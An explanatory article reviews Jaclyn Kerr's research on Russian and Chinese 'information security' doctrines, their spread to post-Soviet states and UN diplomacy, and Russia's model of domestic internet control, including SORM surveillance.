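# Jaclyn Kerr on Russian and Chinese "information security" doctrine and international norms

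## What do Russia and China mean by "information security"?

In official Russian and Chinese usage, "information security" means protecting a country's networks and data, and also protecting its politics and society against harmful content. The usual Western term, "cybersecurity", covers only the protection of computers, networks and data against intrusion, disruption and theft. It leaves out the content layer of the internet, which is what people say, read and watch online. Russia raised the subject at the United Nations in 1998, and China later joined the effort. The United States and its allies objected that a concept of security that includes content would legitimise censorship.

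Jaclyn Kerr is a political scientist who studies how non-democratic states govern the internet. She earned her first degree, in mathematics and Slavic languages and literatures, at Stanford, then worked as a software engineer at Symantec and Comcast. In 2016 she finished a doctoral dissertation in government at Georgetown University on internet regulation and protest movements. Brookings' *Jaclyn A. Kerr*, a curriculum vitae from 2020, lists her at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, from 2016 to 2019. After a year as an adviser at the State Department, she moved in 2020 to the US military's National Defense University. She is now a professor in its College of Information and Cyberspace, according to CISAC's *Jaclyn A. Kerr*, her profile at Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, and NIDS, Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies,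 which dates the post from 2025. She writes in a personal capacity, and her main texts carry notes separating her views from those of the US government.

### Two vocabularies

Kerr (2018), in *Information, Security, and Authoritarian Stability*, describes the Russian concept of information security as the protection of a "national informational space", which includes media, online discussion and other information flows inside the country as well as data and computer networks. It goes with the idea of internet sovereignty, the claim that each state has the right to govern the internet, including its content, within its own territory. The term is easy to misread because Western engineers use "information security" to mean only keeping data confidential, intact and available.

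A hypothetical case shows how much the two concepts differ. A few days before a Russian election, someone uploads a video to a platform with servers abroad. The video seems to show officials stuffing a ballot box, and a million people in Russia watch it.

An American cybersecurity official would see no cybersecurity problem here, because nobody has broken into a computer, knocked a service offline, or stolen or altered data, and the platform is working as its owners intended. If the uploader had hacked a polling station's camera to get the footage, only the hack would be a cybersecurity matter. The video would still count as speech, and under US policy at the time, the Russian government would be in the wrong if it blocked it.

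A Russian official would apply a different test. The President of Russia's *Doctrine of Information Security of the Russian Federation* (2016) defines an information threat as any combination of actions and factors that creates a risk of damage to national interests in the information sphere. Its aims for state security include political and social stability, which a fraud allegation before a vote can plainly disturb. The official can also cite the doctrine's complaint about "biased assessments" of Russian policy in foreign media and, if a human rights group made the video, its claim that foreign intelligence services draw such groups into efforts to destabilise other states. Even genuine footage can count as a threat, because the definition requires a risk of damage but does not require the information to be false.

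The doctrine contains nothing about election videos as such, and the same text counts the citizen's right to receive information among the national interests. So a Russian lawyer could argue the other side. But the argument would take place within information security, whereas an American official would have had no reason to open a cybersecurity file at all. (This holds best for the years before Russia's interference in the 2016 US election, after which the Pentagon began to treat some content as a cyber problem.)

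### The American position

Kerr argues in the 2023 book chapter *Concept Misalignment and Cyberspace Instability* that the United States ran a military policy and a diplomatic policy at the same time and kept them separate.

American military policy focused on technical threats. Planners worried about sabotage of equipment and attacks on power, water and other critical infrastructure, a fear known by the 1990s as the "cyber Pearl Harbor". US military institutions developed around this fear. The first US cyber unit was created in 1998 within the Defense Information Systems Agency. The National Military Strategy of 2004 was the first to treat cyberspace as a domain of conflict. Cyber Command followed in 2010, the Pentagon's first strategy for cyberspace in 2011, and its first joint doctrine for cyberspace operations in 2013. Kerr writes that officials considered several ways of framing threats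 from networks and information, but the emphasis stayed technical, with little attention to public opinion.

The diplomatic policy was internet freedom, which Secretary of State Hillary Clinton set out in a January 2010 speech at the Newseum in Washington. In Kerr's summary, Clinton presented access to an uncensored, universal internet as a human right for the twenty-first century, like the freedoms of expression, association and religion. She accused authoritarian governments by name of lowering an "information curtain", promised American support for tools to get around censorship, and called on states to build norms (shared expectations about how states should behave) for the "global networked commons".

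The two policies were compatible only if national security in cyberspace did not include content. American officials thought this was close to self-evident, so they saw no contradiction in promoting a free flow of information while preparing for attacks on machines. Kerr argues that the same speech looked quite different to a government that did treat content as a security matter. Such a government saw the promise to hand out circumvention tools as a direct challenge to the norms that Russia and like-minded states were promoting for their own protection.

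This is a persuasive account of how the policies fitted together. It describes official categories, in which Americans put words under a separate heading with different people in charge. It does not depend on the stronger claim that Americans thought words were harmless.

### The doctrine of 2000

Vladimir Putin approved Russia's first information security doctrine in September 2000, in the first year of his presidency. A doctrine in this sense states official views and is meant to guide later laws and programmes, but it sets no penalties and gives no operational orders. Kamusella (2026) warns in *The Doctrine of Information Security of the Russian Federation* that a later law or cyberattack may agree with the doctrine without having been caused by it. He traces the text partly to the First Chechen War of 1994 to 1996, when independent and foreign reporters exposed Russian failures and civilian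 deaths, and many officials concluded that the state had lost the "information war".

In the President of Russia's *Information Security Doctrine of the Russian Federation* (2000), information security is the state of protection of Russia's national interests in the information sphere, as a balance of the interests of the individual, society and the state determines them. The information sphere comprises information, its infrastructure, everyone who gathers or spreads it, and the rules that govern their relations. Four national interests follow:

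- constitutional rights to information, together with Russia's "spiritual renewal", moral values and patriotic traditions;
- getting reliable accounts of state policy to the Russian and foreign public;
- a domestic information technology industry;
- the protection of information resources and telecommunication systems against unauthorised access.

Only the last of the four items corresponds to what Americans call cybersecurity. The drafters took it seriously and listed many threats, from malicious software and password attacks to bugging devices in government offices.

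The threats to the first interest are the most revealing, because the drafters counted the Russian state as a source of them. They listed laws that infringe citizens' rights, excessive restrictions on necessary information, and government bodies that ignore federal law on information. The threats from abroad or from within society include foreign organisations that push Russian news agencies out of their domestic market, a mass culture of violence, disinformation, and the illegal use of "special means of influence" on individual and public consciousness.

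The doctrine's media provisions show the same tension. They include a commitment to freedom of mass information and "the prohibition of censorship", but also plans to strengthen state media, step up counterpropaganda and define the status of foreign journalists more precisely. The drafters complained that foreign media were expanding without control in Russia, that foreign special services used media operating there to spread disinformation, and that the law gave too little basis for the restrictions on media freedom that the constitution allows. The doctrine also describes foreign missionaries as a danger.

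The drafters' main worry abroad was information war. They wrote that several states were developing concepts of it, and they feared a new arms race. Russia would seek to prohibit the development, spread and use of what they called the "information weapon".

Kerr argues that this document laid the ground for treating media and information flows as possible threats to political stability, and for seeing large-scale manipulation of information as a form of aggression between states. She also finds some of its language close to that of US military documents and infers that Moscow was partly responding to American strategy. The text supports her on all of this, and its passage on other states' information war concepts fits the inference well. Her summary leaves out the doctrine's liberal half, which bans censorship and lists the Russian government among the threats.

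An idea in Kerr's earlier article helps explain the mixture, though she does not apply it to this passage. Many post-Soviet governments were hybrid regimes, the political science term for non-democratic governments that formally keep elections and constitutional rights and draw part of their legitimacy from them. Such a government has reasons to promise free media and plan for their supervision in the same document.

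### The doctrine of 2016 and its planned successor

Putin signed the second doctrine on 5 December 2016, and it replaced the first. Kerr mentions it only in a note in the 2023 chapter, and only alongside the first doctrine in the 2018 article, as a model for the language of neighbouring states. The description below is therefore based on the doctrine itself.

Information security is now defined as a condition in which individuals, society and the state are protected from domestic and foreign information threats. This protection is supposed to secure constitutional rights, a decent standard of living, sovereignty, territorial integrity, economic development and defence. The wording has changed only slightly since 2000, but the definition now starts from threats rather than from interests that had to balance one another.

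The list of threats opens with foreign states that are building up the means to affect Russia's information infrastructure for military purposes. Next come intelligence services that use "information and psychological tools" to destabilise countries, and that involve religious, ethnic and human rights organisations in the work. The document then accuses foreign media of bias against Russia and discrimination against Russian journalists, and warns that growing "information pressure" on young Russians will erode traditional values. The remaining threats are terrorist recruitment, computer crime, attacks on critical infrastructure, and reliance on foreign electronics and software, which the document says leaves Russia's development dependent on other countries' interests.

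The remedies include having the armed forces improve their means of "information confrontation" and counter psychological operations that undermine patriotic traditions. Infrastructure must keep working in peacetime, under direct threat of attack and in wartime, without foreign control. Participants in the information security system include mass media as well as banks, telecommunication operators and system administrators, whereas an American cyber strategy would be unlikely to give newspapers such a role.

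The meaning of sovereignty in Russian doctrine has also changed. The 2000 doctrine aimed to protect Russia's sovereignty, in the ordinary sense, against informational harm. Its policy towards the network itself was fairly open, since the state was to promote the internationalisation of global information networks and Russia's entry into the world information community as an equal partner. The 2016 doctrine also aimed to protect "information sovereignty" and included plans for a national system to manage the Russian segment of the internet. It still called for international agreements, and criticised the lack of any regulating how states act in the information space.

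The later doctrine drops the ban on censorship. Its nearest provision is a principle of balance between citizens' demand for free exchange of information and restrictions for national security. It also no longer lists government bodies among the dangers to citizens' rights, and though it mentions violations of privacy, it treats them as a kind of crime. These omissions show that the drafters no longer thought they had to promise such protections. They did not by themselves change anyone's legal rights, because neither document is a statute and Article 29 of the Russian constitution, which prohibits censorship, remained in place.

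Specialists noticed the change of tone at once. In *Russia's new Information Security Doctrine* (2017), Katri Pynnöniemi of the Finnish Institute of International Affairs called the text sharper than its predecessor and "almost bellicose", with more concrete threats, and placed it in a line of strategic documents that present Russia as a besieged fortress. Kamusella puts more weight on continuity. He considers the 2000 doctrine, if anything, more explicit about public consciousness, while the later one gave greater prominence to critical infrastructure, deterrence and technological dependence. Both are right about the text, since the concern with content was there from the start, but over sixteen years Russia became readier to manage the network because of it.

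In 2026 Russia's Security Council, the body of senior officials that advises the president, was preparing a new information security doctrine to replace the existing one. In June its deputy secretary, Alexei Shevtsov, said that Russia must secure its sovereignty in the information sphere, as Interfax's *Совбез РФ* (2026) reported. On 10 July Putin met the council's members to discuss threats to information security from new technologies, but the Kremlin's official notice, *Meeting with Security Council members* (2026), does not mention a new doctrine. Kamusella's study, current to 21 August, still covers only the doctrines of 2000 and 2016.

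There is no public sign that Russia has adopted a replacement since then, so the 2016 text appears to be still in force. It is dated, because it builds on the 2015 National Security Strategy, which Russia replaced in 2021. Shevtsov has announced another new strategy for 2027, according to Belkin (2026), in *В Совбезе назвали срок обновления стратегии нацбезопасности РФ*. The digital ministry has also drafted a separate doctrine against cybercrime for the period to 2035, which CNews' *Власти создают доктрину по борьбе с киберпреступностью* (2026) described in July. It is meant to protect citizens and businesses from computer crime and does not replace the information security doctrine.

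### The Chinese concepts

Kerr's evidence is mostly about Russia and the former Soviet region, and she has not made a comparable study of China. China appears in her work as Russia's diplomatic partner and as an early adopter of open, systematic censorship. In her chapter, she attributes a fear of online content to non-democratic governments in general, but for China she relies on the work of the scholars Maria Repnikova and Adam Segal. Chinese official texts support the general claim, though they differ from the Russian ones in vocabulary and form.

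In June 2010, five months after Clinton's speech, China's State Council Information Office declared in a white paper, *The Internet in China*, that the internet on Chinese territory is under Chinese sovereign jurisdiction. It also listed content that nobody may circulate there, including material that subverts state power, endangers national unity or spreads rumours. At the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen in 2015, Xi Jinping extended the claim to all countries, calling for respect for each country's right to choose how it regulates the internet. The comparable term in the Russian doctrines, information sovereignty, does not appear until 2016.

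Chinese lawmakers passed a Cybersecurity Law in November 2016, a month before Putin signed the second Russian doctrine. The Chinese term in its title, *wangluo anquan*, literally means "network security", but Rogier Creemers, a specialist in Chinese internet policy at Leiden University, and his co-translators render it as "cybersecurity". The law defines the term much as an American engineer would, covering attacks, intrusions, the stable operation of networks, and the integrity, confidentiality and availability of data. But it also bans using networks to incite subversion, promote the overthrow of the socialist system or spread false information that disrupts economic and social order. Companies that run networks must stop transmitting prohibited content when they find it.

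The Russian drafters widened the definition of information security, while the Chinese lawmakers kept a technical definition and put content controls alongside it, with the common purpose of protecting sovereignty in cyberspace. The two approaches have a similar practical reach, and the ballot-box video, moved to a Chinese setting, would be open to restriction under either. The Chinese version has more legal force because a statute binds companies directly and a doctrine does not, although Russia also has statutes for this purpose.

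The two governments also differ in what they want to protect. The Russian texts refer often to traditional values, patriotic memory and spiritual life, while the Chinese law is meant to protect the socialist system and its core values. The threats they fear are more alike. In December 2016 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issued a national strategy that lists online infiltration as a danger to political security and harmful information as a danger to culture. Both would fit in the Russian doctrine issued the same month. When the two governments drafted proposals together for the United Nations, they used the Russian term and called the result a code of conduct for information security.

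## How did the idea spread to Russia's neighbours and the United Nations?

By the time Russia and China drafted that code, several of Russia's neighbours had already put "information security", in the broad sense, into their own laws and policies. In a 2018 article in the *International Journal of Communication*, Kerr argues that this happened because governments in the former Soviet region partly copied Russia and partly acted together with it, so anyone who studies them one at a time will miss much of the cause.

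### Copying and coordinating

Kerr argues against the "dictator's dilemma" model, in which a ruler decides how much to restrict the internet. More restriction lowers the risk of protest but harms trade and reputation, so the ruler looks for the point where the two balance.

Kerr objects that the model treats each country as if it decided alone. It also measures only how much a government restricts, although governments differ as much in the tools they use. A permanent national filter and a two-day attack on an opposition website during an election are different techniques, and it makes little sense to treat one as a stricter version of the other. The model also assumes a single decision-maker with nearly perfect information, but in practice many agencies and their helpers improvised with a technology whose political effects they understood poorly.

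Kerr keeps the model as a "useful fiction". She accepts that regime type and fear of unrest predict well whether a government will try to restrict the internet. But she thinks its choice of tools depends at least as much on what it has seen elsewhere, what it can afford, and what its neighbours and the organisations it belongs to have adopted.

She divides these outside influences into diffusion and coordination. In diffusion, governments act separately. Officials imitate a policy they have seen abroad, or another country's choice makes the same choice more or less attractive at home. In coordination, governments adopt a policy together, through agreements and organisations, or because a powerful state puts pressure on a weaker one. The distinction matters to opponents of the policy because diplomats can oppose a treaty, whereas a government can copy another country's decree without anyone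 else's agreement.

### The neighbours' laws

Kerr's main evidence for diffusion is a series of documents that followed the Russian doctrine of 2000:

- In Belarus, the law implementing the national security concept has discussed the internet as a possible threat to "information security" since 2001.
- Uzbekistan's 2002 law on access to information let the state restrict what a person could read in order to protect that person from "negative informational psychological influence".
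- Kyrgyzstan adopted a Program for Information Security in 2005, in vague language that officials could apply to online content.
- Tajikistan's communications regulator urged internet providers before the 2006 presidential election to block sites that aimed to undermine state information policy, "for the purpose of information security".
- Ukraine's president issued a Doctrine of Information Security in July 2009, which covered damage from "incomplete, untimely or unreliable information".

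The Tajik document is the clearest of the three Central Asian cases, since the regulator used the concept to justify blocking political websites before a vote. The Uzbek wording resembles the Russian doctrine's passage on special means of influencing people's minds. The Kyrgyz case shows only that officials had room to restrict content. Kerr takes all three cases from one survey, *Access Controlled* (2010), and does not compare their wording with the Russian text, which would be the most direct test of copying.

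The Belarusian and Uzbek texts came before the "colour revolutions" reached the former Soviet region with Georgia in 2003. In these revolutions, protesters brought down governments after disputed elections. The timing is evidence against the simplest alternative to copying, which is that similar governments responded independently to similar protests. This evidence is weaker for Belarus, because Serbia's uprising of October 2000 had already alarmed Minsk. Fear of protest also explains why a government would want to restrict content better than it explains why several governments would use the same unusual term, "information security", for the restrictions.

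A common Soviet inheritance is harder to rule out. Kerr points out that the regional branches of the KGB, the Soviet security agency, became the security services of many of the new states, and that these services often followed the KGB's Russian successor, the FSB, in laws, technology and vocabulary. The new states could plausibly have copied Russia's doctrines through these ties, but officials who trained in the same Soviet institutions might also have arrived at the same formulas independently. Kerr's evidence makes copying of the doctrines likely but doesn't prove it. Her evidence is firmer for the spread of surveillance technology, where she can name the suppliers and the technical standard.

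Ukraine supports Kerr's claim that the concept spread, but weakens the link to non-democratic rule. Kerr writes that neighbours with similar regimes emulated the Russian doctrine, but Viktor Yushchenko, who signed the Ukrainian one, had come to power through the Orange Revolution of 2004 and led a country with competitive elections. Her reference list includes a July 2009 newspaper article headlined "Yushchenko will protect Ukraine from Russian media". A government that feared Russian television had its own use for a doctrine that treated media as a security matter. In 2017, during the war in the Donbas, Ukraine adopted a new doctrine openly directed at Russian propaganda.

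### The alliances

Coordination is less in doubt, because the governments announced it themselves. The Collective Security Treaty Organization (CSTO) is a Russian-led military alliance of former Soviet states. In December 2010 its secretary-general, Nikolay Bordyuzha, said that an operation called PROXI had found 2,000 websites that could cause "political damage to our states", and that the alliance would shut them down. He said that some stirred up national or religious hatred and others supplied information to terrorist groups. He also said that political forces in Moldova, Georgia, Ukraine and Kyrgyzstan had used the web to manipulate people's moods. The figure of 2,000 is Bordyuzha's, and Kerr does not show how many of the sites closed.

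At the alliance's summit in Astana in August 2011, a few months into the Arab Spring, the leaders agreed to work on joint measures against what President Alexander Lukashenko of Belarus called threats "in the information sphere and cyber space". He cited the events in the Arab states and North Africa as a reason. Bordyuzha said that anyone with information technology could destabilise a country without troops or gunmen. Vladislav Shushin, an adviser in the CSTO secretariat, confirmed to interviewers in 2012 that information security covered a "political-ideological area" as well as technology.

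Kerr also finds cases of Russian pressure. In September 2015, a month after Kyrgyzstan joined the Russian-led Eurasian Economic Union, the head of a Russian state media group, Dmitry Kiselyov, lectured Kyrgyz journalists on their duty to promote national values and stability. He told them that some countries simply disappear and that there was no guarantee Kyrgyzstan would not. Other plans made little progress. The Commonwealth of Independent States, a looser grouping of former Soviet republics, announced a joint cybersecurity centre in September 2012 but had postponed it by December.

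The Shanghai Cooperation Organisation (SCO), which China and Russia lead, carried the idea furthest. Its members agreed a plan of action on information security in 2007 and signed a full agreement in Yekaterinburg in June 2009, which came into force two years later. The threats it lists include the spread of information harmful to other states' political systems and to their "spiritual, moral and cultural environment".

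McKune and Ahmed (2018), in *The Contestation and Shaping of Cyber Norms Through China's Internet Sovereignty Agenda*, describe the SCO as where members tried out these norms before promoting them more widely. As an example of the agreement in practice, they describe a 2015 exercise in Xiamen, China, where officials from the member states practised finding posts that incited terrorism, separatism or extremism, then identifying and arresting the people who had written them. McKune and Ahmed give China a larger role than Kerr does. They argue that China first relied on the Russian idea of information security and later promoted internet sovereignty in its own terms, partly through the yearly Wuzhen conference.

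### From the first resolution to the codes of conduct

Russia raised information security at the UN long before its allies were organised. In December 1998 the General Assembly adopted a Russian resolution on information and telecommunications "in the context of international security", which asked states for their views and created no obligations. The following year Russia submitted a list of principles and threats. McKune (2015), in *An Analysis of the International Code of Conduct for Information Security*, quotes several of the threats, including "unauthorized transboundary influence through information". The principles made no progress at the UN at the time, but she finds them again in the 2009 SCO agreement and, in more polished form, in the codes.

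China, Russia, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan sent the first code to the UN in September 2011 as a draft General Assembly resolution that states could follow voluntarily. Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan later joined as sponsors. The disputed clause, the third pledge in the United Nations' *Letter dated 12 September 2011 from the Permanent Representatives* (2011), would have states cooperate in "curbing the dissemination of information that incites terrorism, secessionism or extremism" and of information that "undermines other countries' political, economic and social stability" or their "spiritual and cultural environment".

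The next attempt was at the World Conference on International Telecommunications, held in Dubai (not Doha, as Kerr writes) in December 2012. Russia, China and several Arab states proposed giving governments more authority over the internet and expanding the role of the UN's telecommunications agency, but they withdrew the proposal during the conference. The resulting treaty states that it does not cover the content of telecommunications, but the United States and many of its allies still refused to sign.

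All six founding members of the SCO submitted a revised code in January 2015. The UN catalogues it as *Letter dated 9 January 2015 from the Permanent Representatives* (2015). The originals are in Chinese and Russian, and the comparison below uses the UN's Chinese text.

| Subject | 2011 code | 2015 code |
|---|---|---|
| Extremist content | Cooperate in curbing information that incites terrorism, secessionism or extremism | Much the same, with incitement to ethnic, racial and religious hostility added |
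| Political stability | Cooperate in curbing information that undermines it | Do not use information technology to interfere in other states' affairs or undermine their stability |
| Spiritual and cultural environment | Protected from harmful information | Not mentioned |
| "Information weapons" | Do not spread them | Not mentioned |
| Freedom of expression | Subject to national laws and regulations | Same rights as offline, subject to the limits in Article 19 of the main UN treaty on civil and political rights |
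| Running the internet | A multilateral international system | The same, with an equal role for all governments |

Kerr writes that the second code endorsed the same basic positions as the first. That fairly describes the sponsors' aims, but the wording on stability changed. Suppose both codes had been in force when the ballot-box video in the earlier example appeared on a foreign platform. Under the 2011 text, Russia could have asked the platform's home government to help curb the video on the grounds that it undermined political stability. The 2015 clause on stability restricts only what states do, so Russia would have had to claim that a foreign government was behind the video, or call it extremist. Russian law defines extremism broadly, so applying that label might not have been difficult. Both codes also reaffirm each state's right to protect its "information space", so Russia could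 have cited either when it blocked the video at home.

In May 2015 Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin oversaw the signing of a bilateral agreement on information security. The press called it a non-aggression pact, and many headlines were about the two countries' promise not to hack each other. Kerr draws attention to the provisions on content, under which the two governments would work together against technology used to "destabilize the internal political and socio-economic atmosphere" or "disturb public order". The promise about hacking may not have meant much, since McKune and Ahmed cite evidence that members of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation (SCO) have targeted one another in digital operations despite their agreements.

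### The objection and the reply

Western governments largely dismissed the 2011 code as an attempt to justify state control of online content and of the bodies that run the internet, according to Grigsby (2015), in *Will China and Russia's Updated Code of Conduct Get More Traction*. Paul Meyer, a former Canadian ambassador for disarmament, wrote in *Seizing the Diplomatic Initiative to Control Cyber Conflict* (2015) that authorities could fit almost anything into the clause on curbing information, which would give an authoritarian regime "wide scope for censorship and repression". He saw a similar problem in the ban on information weapons, an undefined term that might cover a subscription to a magazine that criticised a government.

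The 2015 version answered some of this criticism by replacing national law with an international treaty as the standard for free expression. McKune objects that its drafters focused on the permitted restrictions and said little about the right itself. The UN Human Rights Committee, which interprets the treaty, insists that restrictions must be necessary and proportionate and must not jeopardise the right. McKune argues that the sponsors' own censorship does not credibly meet that standard. McKune and Ahmed find a further gap in the rule against interference. The International Court of Justice held in *Nicaragua v. United States* in 1986 that a prohibited intervention is an act of coercion by a state. The Chinese government also applies the idea of interference to journalists, companies and activists, and to influence without coercion.

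The sponsors presented their case as a matter of equality between states. The 2011 letter called for "the earliest possible consensus on international norms and rules" in a spirit of mutual respect. Andrey Krutskikh, who represented Russia in Dubai, said afterwards that the existing system was "not working well" and accused its defenders of trying "to preserve their present advantages". McKune quotes a Chinese statement of the principle that "no country shall use the Internet to interfere in other countries' internal affairs". These arguments became more persuasive in June 2013, when Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed the extent of American surveillance. Grigsby thought the revised code was aimed at developing countries that wanted the economic benefits of an open internet but feared its disruptive power.

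The sponsors had a reasonable complaint about American dominance, and Meyer conceded part of it. He wrote that the Obama administration had called for global norms in May 2011 and could hardly object when others proposed norms of their own four months later. But the objection to the content clause stands even if the sponsors were right about inequality, because a more equal say in running the internet does not require governments to help one another suppress information.

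### The United Nations since the codes

Russia and China have obtained most of the institutions they wanted at the UN but few of the rules. The General Assembly never adopted either code. A UN group of government experts, which worked by consensus, only "noted" the first one in its 2013 report. The group agreed that state sovereignty applies to information technology on a state's territory, which pleased Moscow and Beijing, and that existing international law applies in cyberspace, which was the main American aim. A larger group "noted" the second code in 2015. In its report, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Developments in the Field of Information* (2015), the group recommended voluntary norms of its own and asked states to respect privacy and free expression.

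In 2018 Russia persuaded the General Assembly, by 119 votes to 46, to open the talks to every member state through a working group. The resolution's preamble refers to a state's right and duty to combat "false or distorted news" that could amount to interference in other states' affairs. This was probably the closest the sponsors came to getting their view of content into a UN text on cyberspace, but a preamble creates no obligation and the vote was divided. In 2021 a separate expert group agreed by consensus that states' covert information campaigns against other states were a growing concern. The group included the United States, which had by then experienced such a campaign itself. It was concerned with secret operations by governments and did not endorse controls on what citizens say.

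A second working group met from 2021 until July 2025, when states agreed to set up a permanent successor, the Global Mechanism. *Unpacking the United Nations Open-Ended Working Group on ICT* (Lopez Conte, 2026), written for UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, traces the group's discussions. The Global Mechanism held an organisational session in March 2026 and its first substantive meeting in New York from 20 to 24 July. The agenda in UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security* covered threats, voluntary norms, international law, measures to build confidence between states, and help for countries with less capacity. Russia had sought something close to this permanent, state-led forum, but France and other Western countries had also campaigned for a permanent body, with a different design. Because the Global Mechanism decides by consensus, neither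 side can use it to impose a definition of security on the other.

Russia and China brought familiar positions to the July meeting. The Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026) reported an official view, evidently Moscow's, that the greatest danger came from the use of technology to undermine sovereignty, violate territorial integrity and interfere in internal affairs. China presented a position paper on cyber governance, which People's Daily (2026) covered on 22 July. According to the state broadcaster China Radio International (2026), the paper added a principle of "digital sovereignty" to the older one of cyber sovereignty. Russia has also wanted a binding treaty on information security for years, and in 2023 it circulated an updated outline with a few allies, including Belarus and North Korea. States have not agreed to negotiate one. Liberal and authoritarian states do not seem to be converging.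 Hulvey, a political scientist, analysed transcripts of televised UN cyber debates and found a lasting division between them.

Russia got a binding treaty on cybercrime. In 2019 it narrowly won a vote to start negotiations, over American and European opposition. The draft it submitted in 2021 would have criminalised several kinds of online speech, including some categories of extremism and incitement to "subversive" activities, but other states rejected those articles. The UN Convention against Cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted without a vote in December 2024, deals mainly with offences such as hacking, online fraud and child sexual abuse material. One clause bars interpreting the treaty as permitting the suppression of human rights, including freedom of expression. Russia and China were among the more than sixty states that signed it in Hanoi in October 2025, while the United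 States did not sign there. The treaty takes effect after forty ratifications.

Human rights groups still think the convention could help governments that punish speech. Its rules on sharing electronic evidence cover any "serious crime", meaning any offence with a maximum sentence of at least four years. A government could therefore make a political post a serious crime and ask another country for the author's data. The other country may refuse, for instance if the act is not a crime under its own law or if it believes the request is meant to punish someone for political opinions. But governments that prosecute such posts would have little reason to refuse each other.

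## How does Russia control information at home, and how does China differ?

For most of the 2010s, the Russian government shaped what people saw online while leaving most of the internet open. It blocked a few sites as examples, pressured the owners of others, monitored users, and backed people who filled online discussion with favourable material. *The Russian Model of Internet Control and Its Significance* (Kerr, 2018) presented this as an alternative to China's systematic filtering. A version appeared in 2019 as a book chapter, *The Russian Model of Digital Control and Its Significance*. Russia has blocked far more since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, so Kerr's description fits the 2010s better than the present.

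### Kerr's Russian model

The Russian government hardly censored the internet in the 2000s, even as it tightened its control of the mainstream media. In December 1999 Putin, then prime minister, met bloggers and the directors of internet companies, rejected a plan for more centralised control and promised to consult them before making new rules. Policy changed after the winter of 2011–2012, when protesters used social media to organise large demonstrations against election fraud.

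Russia introduced a national blacklist of websites in 2012. Kerr writes that officials used it sparingly, gave a legal justification for each category of banned content, and usually targeted individual offenders. They also had a growing set of broad laws. A 2014 law let them block sites for "incitement to extremism or riots" before any trial, and they used it against several leading opposition outlets during the annexation of Crimea. Another law required bloggers with more than 3,000 daily readers to register and follow media rules. Kerr argues that such laws have a chilling effect even when officials seldom enforce them, because nobody can be sure they will be left alone.

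Pressure on owners was less visible. Pavel Durov, who founded VKontakte, Russia's most popular social network, lost his post as chief executive in April 2014 and left the country. By then he had sold his shares, which he said he did under pressure, and businessmen close to the Kremlin ended up with a majority stake. Durov said he had refused to hand over users' data or block pages about the conflict in Ukraine and opposition politician Alexei Navalny's anti-corruption campaign.

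The last part of the model was manipulating content. Paid commenters, youth groups and pro-government bloggers interrupted political discussions or diluted them with harmless entertainment. After flight MH17 was shot down over Ukraine in 2014, they spread several rival explanations at once. Hackers flooded opposition websites with traffic until the sites failed, which could look like a technical fault. Under this system, the ballot-box video described earlier would probably have stayed online, but commenters would have called it a fake, and the website of the group that filmed it might have gone down on election day.

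Kerr warns against treating all this as a deliberate design. She thinks it came partly from disagreements inside the government and failed attempts at stricter censorship. The best example is the 2018 attempt to block Telegram, a messaging app that Durov also founded. *Towards a Russian Internet?* (D'Ortona, Lehne and Zhuang, 2026) recounts how Roskomnadzor, the internet regulator, blocked millions of addresses belonging to Amazon and Google. Unrelated services stopped working, but Telegram stayed available. Kerr's caution turned out to be important, because a government that censors lightly only for lack of equipment will censor more once it has better equipment, while one that does so by choice may not.

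### How SORM works

Russia's surveillance system, SORM, was well developed by then. Its legal basis is a 1995 law that gave the FSB authority to monitor private communications. The government extended it to internet traffic in 1998. A version announced in 2014 was meant to store communications and track particular users' data, and a decree that year required social networks to install SORM equipment too.

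Each internet provider must buy a monitoring device, install it on its network and connect it by a separate cable to the local FSB office. An officer there can select a target and collect the traffic without involving the provider's staff. In most democracies, the phone or internet company receives a court order and carries out the interception itself. Russian law also requires a court's permission, but officers do not have to show it to the provider. The European Court of Human Rights held in *Zakharov v. Russia* (2015) that this arrangement was especially open to abuse. SORM copies traffic but does not block it, and it cannot read well-encrypted messages, which is why the government demanded Telegram's encryption keys before it tried to block the app.

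Kerr found that at least nine other former Soviet states had copied parts of the system by 2018. Outside the Baltic region, only Armenia and Georgia had not. Ukraine, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan had sophisticated systems. Azerbaijan's attempt failed in the 2000s, and it sent security officials to providers and internet cafes instead. In Belarus, much of the equipment came from a Russian company, Digiton. Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan bought monitoring centres from the Israeli offices of two multinationals, NICE Systems and Verint, so a government could adopt the Russian arrangement without Russian equipment. Zavadskaya (2026), in *Russia's new digital authoritarianism*, cites evidence that Russian surveillance technology has since spread to Latin America, the Middle East and Africa.

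### Why other governments might prefer it to China's

China's "Great Firewall" blocks many foreign sites and platforms, and Chinese companies remove prohibited posts from domestic ones. The political scientists Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts found in 2013 that censors tolerated much criticism of the government and concentrated on posts that might lead people to act together. The same scholars later estimated that the Chinese government fabricates about 448 million social media posts a year. Kerr's contrast is therefore one of emphasis, since both governments produce content and choose what to suppress. The large difference in 2018 was that most Russians could still open Facebook or YouTube, while people in China needed special tools to do so.

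Kerr thought the Russian approach suited hybrid regimes because open censorship exposes their constitutional promises as empty. Such censorship can also reduce their support at home and abroad and give protesters a new grievance. But doing nothing is dangerous for a government that rigs elections, as the protests of 2011–2012 showed. Deniable methods let these governments exert some control without censoring openly.

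Kerr expected the Russian approach to spread more easily than China's because it needs less money, skill and organisation. A national filter requires specialised equipment and control over the points where traffic enters the country. Almost any government can pass a vague law, prosecute a few people and pay a team of commenters. The approach could spread especially easily among former Soviet states because they had similar laws and security services and overlapping media markets. The argument is sensible, and the spread of SORM supports it within the region. Kerr presented the approach's spread to countries further away as a prediction.

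### After the invasion

Within weeks of invading Ukraine in February 2022, Russia blocked Facebook, Instagram and Twitter, and made it an offence to call the war a war. Kerr (2022), in *Runet's Critical Juncture*, notes that pressure to disconnect Russia also came from abroad. Some of the companies that carry international internet traffic planned to stop serving Russia, and Ukraine asked ICANN, the body that coordinates internet addresses, to remove the ".ru" domain, but ICANN refused. Kerr points out that if such efforts had succeeded, Western companies and governments would have helped the Kremlin reach its most repressive goal, a Russian internet cut off from the world.

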